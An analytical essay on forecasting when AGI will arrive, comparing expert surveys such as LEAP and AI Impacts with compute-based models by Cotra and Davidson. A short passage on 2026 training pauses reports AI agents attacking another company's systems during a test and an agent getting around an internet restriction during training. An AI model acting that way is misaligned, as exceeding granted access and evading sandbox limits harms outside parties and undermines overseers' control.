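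Researchers' forecast date for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Three revisions in the same direction are too few to prove anything, but they suggest researchers reacted too slowly to the evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked them about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would exist before 2100.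 If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to quote 2050, the date by which experts see even odds of AGI if it arrives this century. They put a 20% chance on it not arriving this century, so their overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. On the institute's figures, this happens in about 2057.

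Surveying the same people again lets the institute tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of one to ten. Experts raised their average by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. About three quarters of all participants, including members of the public, stayed within one point of their first answer.

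Since no outside referee can declare that AGI has arrived, panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that it has. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers to another LEAP question as ordinary probabilities, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has progressed rapidly. An expert could give that answer because she is sure that 23% will say so, or because she sees a 23% chance that everyone will.

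### Ask for a year or ask for a probability

AI Impacts found the gap between tasks and occupations by accident, but it deliberately tests another effect of wording. It asks half of its respondents in which years the chance of a milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance of the milestone within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both versions.

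The respondents didn't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023, whose medians were as follows:

| Milestone | Years until even odds | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

For tasks, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance 20 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues got almost the same result after fitting curves to the answers, with 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. They don't know which group is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which makes the published date of 2047 an average of two quite different forecasts.

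One likely cause is that people take hints from the numbers they are shown. Respondents who see "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may assume that they should spread their probabilities over those periods. The wording can matter even more for rare events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave percentages, but one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Those respondents were college graduates, and AI researchers are presumably better with numbers.

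The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made it harder for them to believe that machines will soon do everything. Some may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions.

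Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations, from both ways of asking, into a single forecast that gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He thinks a single forecast is better because readers will otherwise pick the date they like. Of seven academic articles he found that quoted a date from the 2023 survey, six quoted only the date for tasks and none quoted only the date for occupations. But 2073 is a compromise between answers to questions that respondents seem to have understood differently, so it is hard to say whose opinion it represents.

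The combined forecast also hides how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For occupations, their probabilities for 2100 cluster near zero and near one, so the average is close to almost nobody's view. Respondents may not know how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked some of them how far they differed from the typical researcher on the date for tasks, only 10% said "a lot".

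Adamczewski allows in a footnote that expert opinion on the subject may be "undefined or unstable", which seems right. Most researchers probably have no date in mind until someone asks, and then they build one from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the survey can't establish the year in which researchers really expect AGI, but it can still show changes in their views, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost constant. Both dates moved substantially earlier after 2022, and in 2023 both groups of respondents gave an earlier date for even odds on tasks than the combined 2022 forecast had, so quirks of wording don't explain the shift.

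### What a crowd might know

In her *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model, where one exists, would be better than a survey. Without one, governments and companies still have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they use the guesses of thousands of informed people than those of whoever is in charge.

Expert surveys can draw on knowledge that no equation includes, such as what a researcher learns about the obstacles from spending a year trying to make AI agents reliable. Respondents also don't have to agree on a model. Some may be extrapolating computing power, while others are thinking about missing ideas or how long laboratories take to adopt anything, and the combined forecast reflects all of them. A respondent can also informally allow for a discovery that makes training computation irrelevant, a possibility that Cotra's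 model has no term for.

Averaging also removes individual mistakes, as long as people don't all make the same ones. Suppose each of $n$ people typically misses the true date by $\sigma$ years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$. The average of their answers then typically misses by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If 1,580 people each miss by about 20 years and their errors are independent, their average misses by only about six months. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average misses by about ten years, and asking a million more people would barely help. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same products. Their forecast for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT, so they were probably reacting to much the same news.

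Most respondents also haven't thought about the question for long. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. One question asked how much AI progress would have slowed over the past decade if various inputs, such as funding or researchers' effort, had been halved. So many people answered "not at all" or "completely" that Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings. When respondents named a job that machines would take over last, more of them chose one in computing and mathematics than in any other field. Three years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, which counts against their prediction but doesn't prove it wrong, since writing code is only part of those jobs.

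Critics worry most about selection, but the part anyone has measured is small. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a defender of the survey put the largest such effects at about 1.5-fold. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and that group was 84% as likely as average to respond. If half of those invited had studied in Asia, correcting for this would move the forecast by less than a year, while changing the form of the question moves it by 17 years.

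Nobody can correct in the same way for people who were never invited. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers see new models first, but they also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress, so a sample full of them would have its own bias.

Forecasts depend heavily on which group is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Two months later, the LEAP experts gave 2050. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% of them said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of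 intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to satisfy than LEAP's definition. The poll is also too small to be strong evidence.

Readers also can't inspect the reasoning behind a survey answer. Crox could find and replace Davidson's growth rates, but if a respondent who writes "2060" has made the same mistake, nobody will find it. The Forecasting Research Institute partly solves this by collecting its panellists' reasons and publishing an analysis of them. However, a panellist can give a good reason without saying how many years it shifts their forecast.

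### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as which students would do well or which prisoners would break parole. The rules did about as well or better in all but one. By 1996 Meehl and William Grove had found 136 such comparisons, and the experts had clearly done better in only eight.

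Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a formula that just adds up a few relevant scores, with equal weight on each, often predicts outcomes better than experts who have seen the same scores. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements often did better too, because it applied the expert's rules more consistently than the expert did. Philip Tetlock then spent about twenty years collecting forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of the experts. Grace and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution about their own results.

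The success of simple formulas elsewhere doesn't show that explicit models can forecast AGI well. A parole board can use thousands of past cases to find out which facts about a prisoner predict reoffending, but there are no past cases of AGI. Dawes's crude formulas didn't need precise weights, but someone still had to know which scores were relevant and whether a high score was good or bad. Researchers could also check the formulas' predictions against what happened, which is how we know they worked. No AGI model has passed such a test, and the most important parameters in these models often come from the same kind of judgement that Meehl's formulas replaced.

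Meehl also described a situation in which people should overrule the formula. An equation that works on ordinary evenings gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg. A government ban on large training runs would similarly undermine any forecast based on computing trends, and a panellist could take account of it as soon as she heard about it. But people see such exceptions too often, which is one reason the formulas kept predicting better than they did.

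The research does apply to parts of an AGI model. Chip prices and training budgets have long records, and Tetlock's results suggest that extrapolating from them will usually predict next year's values better than an expert's hunch. Dawes's finding about consistency should apply too, since a model produces the same forecast whether the question is about a year or a probability.

Tetlock and his colleagues identified superforecasters in a tournament that began in 2011, by scoring ordinary volunteers on large numbers of questions about world events. Most of those questions had answers within about a year. Nobody has scored enough 25-year forecasts to know whether superforecasters are also accurate that far ahead, and a forecaster who does well by assuming that little will change may do badly with a technology that changes quickly.

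### Always twenty years away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined past predictions of AI, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The oldest came from 1950. More than a third of the 95 placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts' and to predictions whose dates had already passed.

Saying "twenty years" every year can be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always see about a 50% chance of it arriving within the next 20 years. But a person who had held that view since 1960 would have given AGI about an 83% chance of arriving by 2012. When it didn't arrive, she should have lowered her estimate of the yearly chance, as Davidson's rule does automatically.

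Armstrong and Sotala could study only people who had published a date, and people with exciting dates may be more likely to publish them. Michie's audience, who weren't promoting books, did better. The record is therefore better evidence about prominent predictors than about anonymous surveys. Still, AI Impacts' 2024 forecast put the milestone for tasks 18 years away, in the middle of the range where many earlier predictions failed. The 2016 survey had put it 45 years away. The newer forecast may well be better, since researchers in 2024 had seen far more capable systems than anyone had in 1970, but an expert survey can still make the same error as the earlier predictions.

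### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot be scored yet, but people have also forecast the inputs to the models. The best comparison with a model comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, read one another's arguments and revised their answers. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that helped others improve. Some of the questions covered quantities that Cotra had estimated two years earlier.

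The tournament's forecasters underestimated the cost of training. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by 2030 was about $100 million, and even a forecast near the top of the range was only $250 million. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, during the tournament or shortly before it. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year from there, they passed the 2030 median in 2023. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 looked too aggressive to some people at the time, but it was far closer to what happened.

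ChatGPT hadn't come out when the participants made their forecasts, but GPT-3 had, and Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it for computing. This evidence makes their mistakes harder to excuse, especially since the experts and superforecasters had months to point it out to one another. Discussion evidently doesn't help much when hardly any of the participants follow the relevant numbers.

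The tournament's forecasters seem to have predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. She assumed that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, which was too slow, and their answers implied faster progress. But the tournament only asked about training image classifiers up to 2030, so deriving a rate for AGI from the answers requires some extrapolation.

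Replacing Cotra's figures for spending, chips and algorithms with the tournament's, while keeping her training requirement, moves her model's median AGI date from about 2050 to about 2090. Epoch AI's measured growth rates moved the date in Davidson's version of the model the other way, into the 2030s. Cotra forecast these inputs more accurately than the tournament's 169 forecasters, though she too was much too cautious overall.

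This isn't quite a fair test of the participants' views on AGI, because nobody asked them about Cotra's training requirement. Companies spend more on training when they think AGI is near. Someone who shared her estimate would probably have forecast bigger budgets, so combining it with the participants' budget forecasts may produce an AGI forecast that nobody believes.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

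Experts did better than superforecasters on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Surprises like these tend to have common causes, so a handful of AI questions amounts to only one or two independent tests. But both groups underestimated AI progress, as did Cotra on most of her inputs.

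LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more recent. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The horizon has to double about every seven months, as it did before growth sped up, to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time it would reach about 6.4 hours, so the new result also came earlier than the extrapolation predicted, but it was much less surprising.

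The experts also expected horizons to reach eight hours by 2030. Given their own figure of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, each doubling after that must take well over two years. They probably answered the two questions separately, without checking that one trend could fit both, though they may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown in 2027. Dawes's formulas removed this kind of inconsistency, and anyone who draws the curve will notice it.

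The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts. They may have learned more from that tournament than the experts did.

### Survey medians next to model medians

The table compares Cotra's and Davidson's medians with those of surveys from about the same time. The survey median for 2020 comes from *Forecasting AI Progress*, whose questionnaire went out in late 2019, and is for machines that could do almost every task. The later survey medians come from AI Impacts.

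| Year | Model | Model median | Survey median, tasks | Survey median, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | 2052 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Davidson | 2040 | 2047 | 2116 |

The models predicted dates seven or eight years earlier than the surveys' dates for tasks, and both sets of dates moved about a dozen years earlier between 2020 and 2023. That agreement is surprisingly close for methods with so little in common, but it may be partly luck because the milestones differ. The surveys included physical work, which Davidson's model left out, and that alone could account for seven years. The 2023 gap also grows from seven years to 76 if the models are compared with the surveys' dates for occupations instead of tasks.

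By 2026 the gap had grown. When Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, his overall date for full automation was 2030, twenty years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. Some of the gap comes from LEAP's demanding definition, and from the need for most of a panel to agree that AGI has arrived. The rest seems to come from different views about whether current trends will last. Crox's model mostly assumes they will, whereas LEAP's experts apparently expect progress to slow within a year or so, at least on METR's tasks. Some may be thinking of chip shortages or regulation, and others of the difference between benchmarks and real jobs. Their median doesn't show how many years each reason added.

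## How untested assumptions hide inside an explicit model

Unlike a survey median, a model should show the reasons behind its forecast, because the modeller has to write down every step. In practice, most readers see a date and a list of parameters, and few check the code that connects the two or ask what the modeller left out.

### A curve in the code

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a best guess of $10^{36}$ FLOP for AGI with 2020 algorithms, and 10,000 times less, or $10^{32}$, for AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Visitors to the model's website can change both the AGI requirement and the gap between the two requirements. The program calculates the requirements for 5%, 10% and 50% of tasks from the AGI requirement and the gap. To see the rule it uses, visitors have to look in a spreadsheet or in the code for Epoch's *Full Takeoff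 Model*, which Epoch published with a note advising people not to look at it yet.

Call the AGI requirement $R$ and the gap $G$. The code takes the seventh root of the gap, $u = G^{1/7}$, and sets the requirements for 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of tasks at

$$R_{50} = \frac{R}{u^{4}}, \quad R_{20} = \frac{R}{u^{7}}, \quad R_{10} = \frac{R}{u^{8.5}}, \quad R_{5} = \frac{R}{u^{9.5}}$$

Since $u^7$ is the gap, the 20% requirement comes out correctly. But the 5% requirement equals $R_{20}/u^{2.5}$, so it falls further below the 20% requirement as the gap grows.

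Suppose you come to believe that the hardest tasks need much more computation than you thought, perhaps because AI can learn them only through long runs of trial and error. AlphaStar, which learned partly that way, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. You raise the AGI requirement to $10^{39}$ FLOP. Your view of the easiest 20% of tasks hasn't changed, so you also raise the gap to $10^7$, which keeps the requirement for 20% automation at $10^{32}$ FLOP. The third column of this table shows what Davidson's code does with the new numbers. The last column uses an alternative curve that a critic of the model proposed.

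| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess (FLOP) | Harder AGI, Davidson's curve | Harder AGI, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.7 \times 10^{30}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{29}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 10% | $1.4 \times 10^{31}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 50% | $5.2 \times 10^{33}$ | $10^{35}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{36}$ |
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ | $10^{39}$ |

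If you assume AGI is harder to reach, the requirement for AI to do 5% of tasks falls almost twelvefold on Davidson's curve, even though you learned nothing about easy tasks. This affects the whole forecast, because investors in the model start spending heavily once AI can do 6% of tasks. Under the new assumption, they start about two and a half years sooner.

The effect can even outweigh an increase in the AGI requirement. Kokotajlo set the AGI requirement to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP and the gap to 100. Raising them to $10^{33}$ and $10^5$ would make both AGI and 20% automation harder to reach, yet the 5% requirement would fall by a factor of about 3.5 and investors would wake up earlier.

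Good news about AGI has the opposite effect. If AI able to do 20% of tasks needs only a simple trick, such as reasoning step by step, to do the rest, the gap shrinks to 1 and every requirement becomes $10^{32}$ FLOP. AGI then takes 10,000 times less compute, but 5% automation takes 27 times more, so investors take notice three years later. This delay offsets much of the benefit, and AGI arrives only a little over a year sooner.

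The critic's curve sets the early requirements as fixed fractions of the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. Automating 10% takes 0.139 of that requirement, and automating 5% takes 0.037. He chose these fractions to reproduce Davidson's best guess, so the two curves give different results only when the inputs change. With the simple trick, AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner on the critic's curve, compared with one year sooner on Davidson's. With the harder AGI, the wake-up date doesn't change, and AI takes 11 years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, compared with 8.6 on Davidson's curve.

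The critic's alternative curve also rests on a questionable assumption. When AGI becomes 1,000 times harder, his requirement for 50% automation rises almost 1,000-fold, but Davidson's rises about 19-fold. Someone who has learned only that the last few tasks are harder has no particular reason to accept either number. The critic grants that his curve has drawbacks and offers it only to expose Davidson's assumption.

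Davidson's defence is that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they probably bunch together below it too. That is a sensible default without other information, but elsewhere in his report he expects the gap between 1% and 20% automation to be at least roughly as big as the gap between 20% and 100%, and his curve makes it about half as big. When the critic adjusted the alternative curve to fit this expectation, the predicted date of AGI moved a little over two years earlier.

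Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, but all of them used the same curve, so none could have revealed the problem. The curve is a structural assumption, so someone had to read the code to find it.

The definition of a parameter can also conceal an assumption. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do all the cognitive tasks in the economy of the early 2020s, but automation tends to create new kinds of work, and AI may be bad at some of them. He suggests that users who worry about this include the new tasks when they choose the AGI requirement. But to do that they would need to know how many new tasks will appear before AGI does, which depends on how long AGI takes, and that is what they are using the model to estimate.

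### Parameters that move together

Davidson tested which parameters matter most by moving each one from a conservative value to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The AGI requirement had the largest effect on the speed of takeoff, his term for the transition from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The gap had the second-largest effect. This kind of sensitivity analysis is useful if you are unsure about one number and confident about the rest, but whatever makes one parameter higher than expected may change others as well.

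One of Davidson's main conclusions depends on ignoring this. He argues that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. A larger gap means that 20% automation requires less compute, so capable AI systems arrive sooner and have longer to speed up research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his report, presents this as a lesson even for readers who don't accept that computation determines capability.

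The conclusion follows in the model if the user changes only the gap. But suppose the gap is large because companies have trouble fitting AI into their work. Then AI labour on some tasks may also be a poor substitute for human labour on the others. In the model, that means a lower value of the substitution parameter $\rho$. If $T$ is the date of AGI and $\rho$ changes with the gap, the full effect of a larger gap is

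$$\frac{dT}{dG} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial G} + \frac{\partial T}{\partial \rho}\,\frac{d\rho}{dG}$$

Davidson's experiment measures the first term, which is negative, so AGI comes earlier. The second term is positive if a larger gap goes with a lower $\rho$, since weaker substitution delays AGI.

The second term could be large. In Davidson's equations, automating a share $f$ of research tasks multiplies research effort by at most

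$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1-1/\rho}$$

With his $\rho$ of −0.5, automating half of the tasks speeds up research by a factor of up to 8, but with a $\rho$ of −1.25, the maximum is 3.5.

The critic who examined the code tried this combination, raising the gap from $10^4$ to $10^7$, lowering $\rho$ to −1.25 and keeping the AGI requirement at $10^{36}$ FLOP. He also removed an option that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving AI more time to think. In the model, takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later, the reverse of Davidson's conclusion.

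This shows that the conclusion can fail, but not that it usually does, because the critic picked the values. The thinking-time option alone brings AGI forward by about five years on Davidson's best guesses, so removing it may explain much of the reversal. The critic removed it because companies struggling to adopt AI might pay only for models that are cheap to run. That seems doubtful for AI research, given that OpenAI's median researcher was spending about $600 a day on agents by August 2026.

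Davidson correlated some of the inputs in his Monte Carlo simulation. If spending grew quickly in one area of AI, it usually grew quickly in the others, and a higher AGI requirement usually came with a larger gap. He also rejected any draw which implied that the AI of the time could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. But he had to choose the correlations himself, and he suspects he made them too strong.

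Correlations between inputs mostly affect how likely very early and very late dates are. Suppose two uncertain inputs each typically move the date by five years. If they are independent, they typically move it by about seven years combined. If their correlation is 0.8, they typically move it by about nine and a half, though the median may be the same.

Forecasters don't always agree on the direction of a correlation. The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model so that AI that gets better at coding quickly also tends to get better at choosing research directions quickly. AI research accelerates at least as sharply as it did in the group's earlier model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where superhuman coders arrive in 2027. So in this model, early automation of coding is a sign that superintelligence will follow soon. Kokotajlo isn't sure that is right, because if full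 automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and progress might be extremely fast once AI can use it.

### Are present methods enough?

All of the compute-based models assume that some amount of computation would be enough for AGI. Davidson gives an unusually concrete version of this premise, which is that experts in 2020 could have trained an AGI if they had been given a vast amount of computing power and two to five years to experiment with it, and that better algorithms since then have only reduced the amount needed.

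His main safeguard against being wrong is a small probability that the requirement is out of reach. Cotra set this probability at 10%, and he cut it to 4% when he adapted her distribution. Neither number came from a measurement, yet this probability limits how much the forecast can reflect doubts about the whole approach.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence however big they get. People and animals learn how the world works largely by watching it and acting in it, and little of that knowledge is in text. In his view, a system trained to predict the next word doesn't acquire a model of the world that it can plan with. He has also argued that such a system's errors accumulate. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer avoids this 37%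 of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never does.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related objection that neural networks do well on problems similar to those they trained on but perform unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He argues that more data and computation make unfamiliar problems rarer without teaching the network to reason about them. He thinks AI also needs explicit rules and symbols, like those in older kinds of programs.

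If LeCun or Marcus is right, AGI requires both a missing idea and enough computation to use it. The compute-based models calculate only when developers will have enough computation. Suppose a model gives even odds of AGI within six years, but you think there is a 40% chance that an important idea is missing. If one is missing, you give researchers a 5% chance of finding it each year, or about 26% within six years. Your probability of AGI within six years should then be about 35% instead of 50%. A doubt of this size affects the forecast more than most of the parameters on a model's website.

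The usual reply is that such objections have a poor record. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the past ten years had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Progress since then supports him. LeCun's calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but AI agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, partly because they test their work and fix what fails. In 2023 another critic of Davidson's model argued that AI built with existing methods would assist workers rather than replace them until someone solved the problem of common sense. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. But people still direct that work, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November 2026, so the sceptics could still be right about *general* intelligence.

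Critics can also fairly object that progress came from new ideas, since today's reasoning models and agents aren't just larger versions of GPT-3. This doesn't refute the premise, because modellers count every new method as an increase in effective compute. Whatever produces AGI, modellers can say that it saved a very large amount of 2020-style computation. That makes the premise almost impossible to test, because nobody can give the experts of 2020 that much computation and see whether they could have built AGI.

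Karnofsky used a version of this defence in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he wrote that the argument in Cotra's report doesn't depend on modern deep learning being the method that produces AGI and doesn't rule out a change of paradigm. If brute force would work, a better paradigm can only make AGI arrive sooner. But this defence is not enough for a forecast that extrapolates growth in effective compute, because measurements of algorithmic progress compare old and new methods at the same level of ability. If no existing method has an ability at any scale, no such comparison is possible, and the measured trend can't be used to predict when that ability will arrive.

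Kokotajlo takes two possible limitations seriously. AI systems don't keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people do to learn something new. He isn't sure that AI has to overcome either limitation to automate AI research. A company could collect experience from all the running copies of its model and use it to update the model regularly. Once research was moving faster, AI could help find whatever was still missing.

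This premise is more modest than Davidson's because it only requires present methods to be good enough to automate research. It is also easier to check, and the evidence so far is mixed. Agents write most of the code at a leading company but have contributed little to the contest to train a small language model faster.

### Data, investors and pauses

Davidson's model includes chips, money and researchers, but no training data. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, the amount of data a developer should use grows with the square root of training computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much data each year, or 56 times as much after five years. The amount of text people write doesn't grow that fast. Omitting data from the model therefore means assuming that developers will make up the difference somehow.

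The AI Futures Project says its model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make his forecast a little later, at least where developers can't fully rely on AI-generated text and exercises.

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026 if trends continued and nobody learned to use data more efficiently. AI has kept improving anyway, helped by generated data and practice on tasks that a computer can grade. A data shortage could still delay the automation of work whose results take months to appear or are hard to judge. In Davidson's terms, that would affect the last tasks much more than the first 20%.

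Such a shortage might also change how investors behave. Davidson doubts that takeoff could last for decades unless AGI takes an extremely large amount of computation, because he expects AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to attract so much investment that companies would soon reach AGI. The critic instead imagines that AI quickly takes over the easy tasks, the harder ones have to wait for good data, and disappointed investors cut their spending. Takeoff would then be slow even if AGI needed only a moderate amount of computation.

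In Davidson's simulations, companies devote a growing share of the economy to AI after wake-up until they reach a ceiling, so investors never lose interest. He calls these investment assumptions "hacky". Some of his simulations still have long takeoffs for other reasons, and after adjusting for what the model omits, he gave a 20% chance of a takeoff lasting more than ten years.

Davidson says which way each omission probably biases his results. For example, delays in adopting AI would make AGI arrive later, and a sudden jump in capability would make takeoff faster. The critic replies that this helps only if the rest of the model is roughly right. He imagines someone who forecasts how many meals a person will eat next week by multiplying the person's number of children by a random number. The forecaster could correctly point out that the estimate will be too low if the person gets hungrier,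 but the estimate would still be useless.

That comparison is too harsh on a model that includes several well-measured trends, but the general point is right. Knowing the direction of one bias doesn't tell you whether the final date is too early or too late. One participant in a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* described another forecast that was open to the same problem because its probabilities didn't account for delays from outside AI or mistakes in the model.

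Davidson did not account for an unusually large effort to slow AI down out of caution. The AI Futures Project leaves out slowdowns because its forecasters decided that a forecast that assumes the fastest technically feasible progress would be more informative than an estimate of how likely slowdowns of various sizes are. Time horizons and coding uplift help a forecaster judge what engineers could achieve, but they are little help in predicting what a government will forbid, so estimating the likelihood of slowdowns requires different evidence.

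This condition excludes pauses like those of 2026. In August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the 28th, after its agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. It also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, an agent got around an internet restriction during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. These were decisions about safety, so a forecast of what is technically feasible leaves them out.

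OpenAI's two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast that spans years. But the company paused because its agents had become capable enough to cause serious trouble, and more capable agents could cause worse. If so, slowdowns become more likely as AGI gets closer, and a forecast that assumes no slowdown may be least accurate around the date it predicts. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 if nobody slows development down. A one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that would lower the probability to 45%.

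The condition is also hard to apply. If a company stops training its agents until it can control them, it's unclear whether that is a choice or a technical limit. The same forecaster thinks it plausible that AI's honesty and reliability, more than its skill, will hold back the automated coder. A company can't dismiss its programmers if it doesn't trust what replaces them. If the automated coder hasn't arrived by 2030, people may disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was never met.

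### Whose guesses?

Many of the parameters in these models are the modeller's own estimates, such as Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude. He considered how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which was trained with about 300 times less computation, and guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. That suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

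He also looked at human brains. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add roughly 120 points, which seemed enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might take 100 times as much training computation, so this suggested a gap of two orders of magnitude. Davidson says he was extrapolating "heroically", since nobody has a brain ten times the normal size. He settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander calls the considerations behind this estimate hand-wavy.

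Forecasters sometimes used their judgement instead of the available measurements. Most studies that Davidson knew of found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. He used two and a half years, following Cotra, because he expected slower progress on the algorithms that would matter for AGI. He estimated that a shorter doubling time would have moved his AGI forecast two to five years earlier.

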